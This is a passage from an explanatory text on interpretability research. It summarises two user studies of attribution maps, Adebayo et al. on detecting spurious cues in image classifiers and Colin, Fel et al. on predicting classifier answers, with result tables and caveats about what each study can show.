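Specialists in explanation methods found the horse tags and the X-ray letters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether other users would notice such flaws. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images of other classes. They counted the network as flawed if its prediction switched to the class linked to the cue more than 85% of the time.

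They first compared maps from four gradient methods with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows their visual similarity, where 1 means identical. A good method should score high for a network that relies on the tag and low for one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, ignores tag | Dog photos, relies on tag | Dog photos, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
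| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, so a user could easily have mistaken a sound network for a flawed one. The similarity measure may exaggerate this, because two maps also score higher when they are dark in the same places. When the cue was a blurred background, the similarity for flawed networks was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps largely failed to show that cue.

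The researchers then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible misleading cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The table gives the median ratings.

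| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful, but they still gave the flawed model a neutral rating of 3, one point below the sound model. Only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model.

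This is evidence against relying on gradient maps to find unknown flaws, but the study tested no black-box attribution method, so it can't show whether LIME or SHAP would do better. The finding also may not apply to all explanations, since *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

### Predicting what a model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 online workers and assigned each to a single condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and did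 not depend on the classifier.

There were three tasks, with about 30 people per group in each:

- **Huskies and wolves:** the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** it distinguished two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by leaf shape.
- **Foxes:** it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images shown were ones it had got wrong.

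The husky task comes from the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a deliberately biased classifier. LIME's explanations helped participants notice the bias, so a black-box method had already exposed this kind of shortcut.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over seeing no map.

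| Map | Access | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | – | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| Gradient times input | White-box | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
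| Plain gradient | White-box | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |

Occlusion, a black-box method, beat four of the five white-box methods on huskies and wolves and tied with Grad-CAM on leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Scores depended more on the task than on access to the network. The plain gradient, for example, had the lowest score of the six on huskies and wolves but nearly the highest on leaves.

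The groups were small, so the narrower gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference. Occlusion was the only black-box method tested. The participants were lay people, and Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert, so the results may not apply to radiologists or security analysts.

### Why a precise map may not help

Colin and colleagues also used the deletion test to score each method's faithfulness. Methods with higher scores were not more useful, and may even have been slightly less useful. This doesn't prove that precision is unimportant, because the deletion test is an unreliable measure of precision. Still, there are good reasons to expect usefulness and precision to differ.

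One factor is complexity. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can learn from it. If a network adds up thousands of weak cues, a correct attribution consists of thousands of small scores, and a person can't turn them into a rule after seeing 15 images. But a coarse patch of colour over the snow is enough to suggest the rule "snow means wolf". Colin and colleagues found that the simplest maps were the most useful on images of huskies and wolves, but they found no clear pattern on images of leaves.

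Another reason is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A map might correctly mark a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to pointed ears or round ones. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. For the foxes, the regions were very similar under every method, which may explain why no method helped. Redrawing a picture until the classifier changes its answer, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-rays, can show what has to change as well as where. Colin and colleagues tested only attribution maps.
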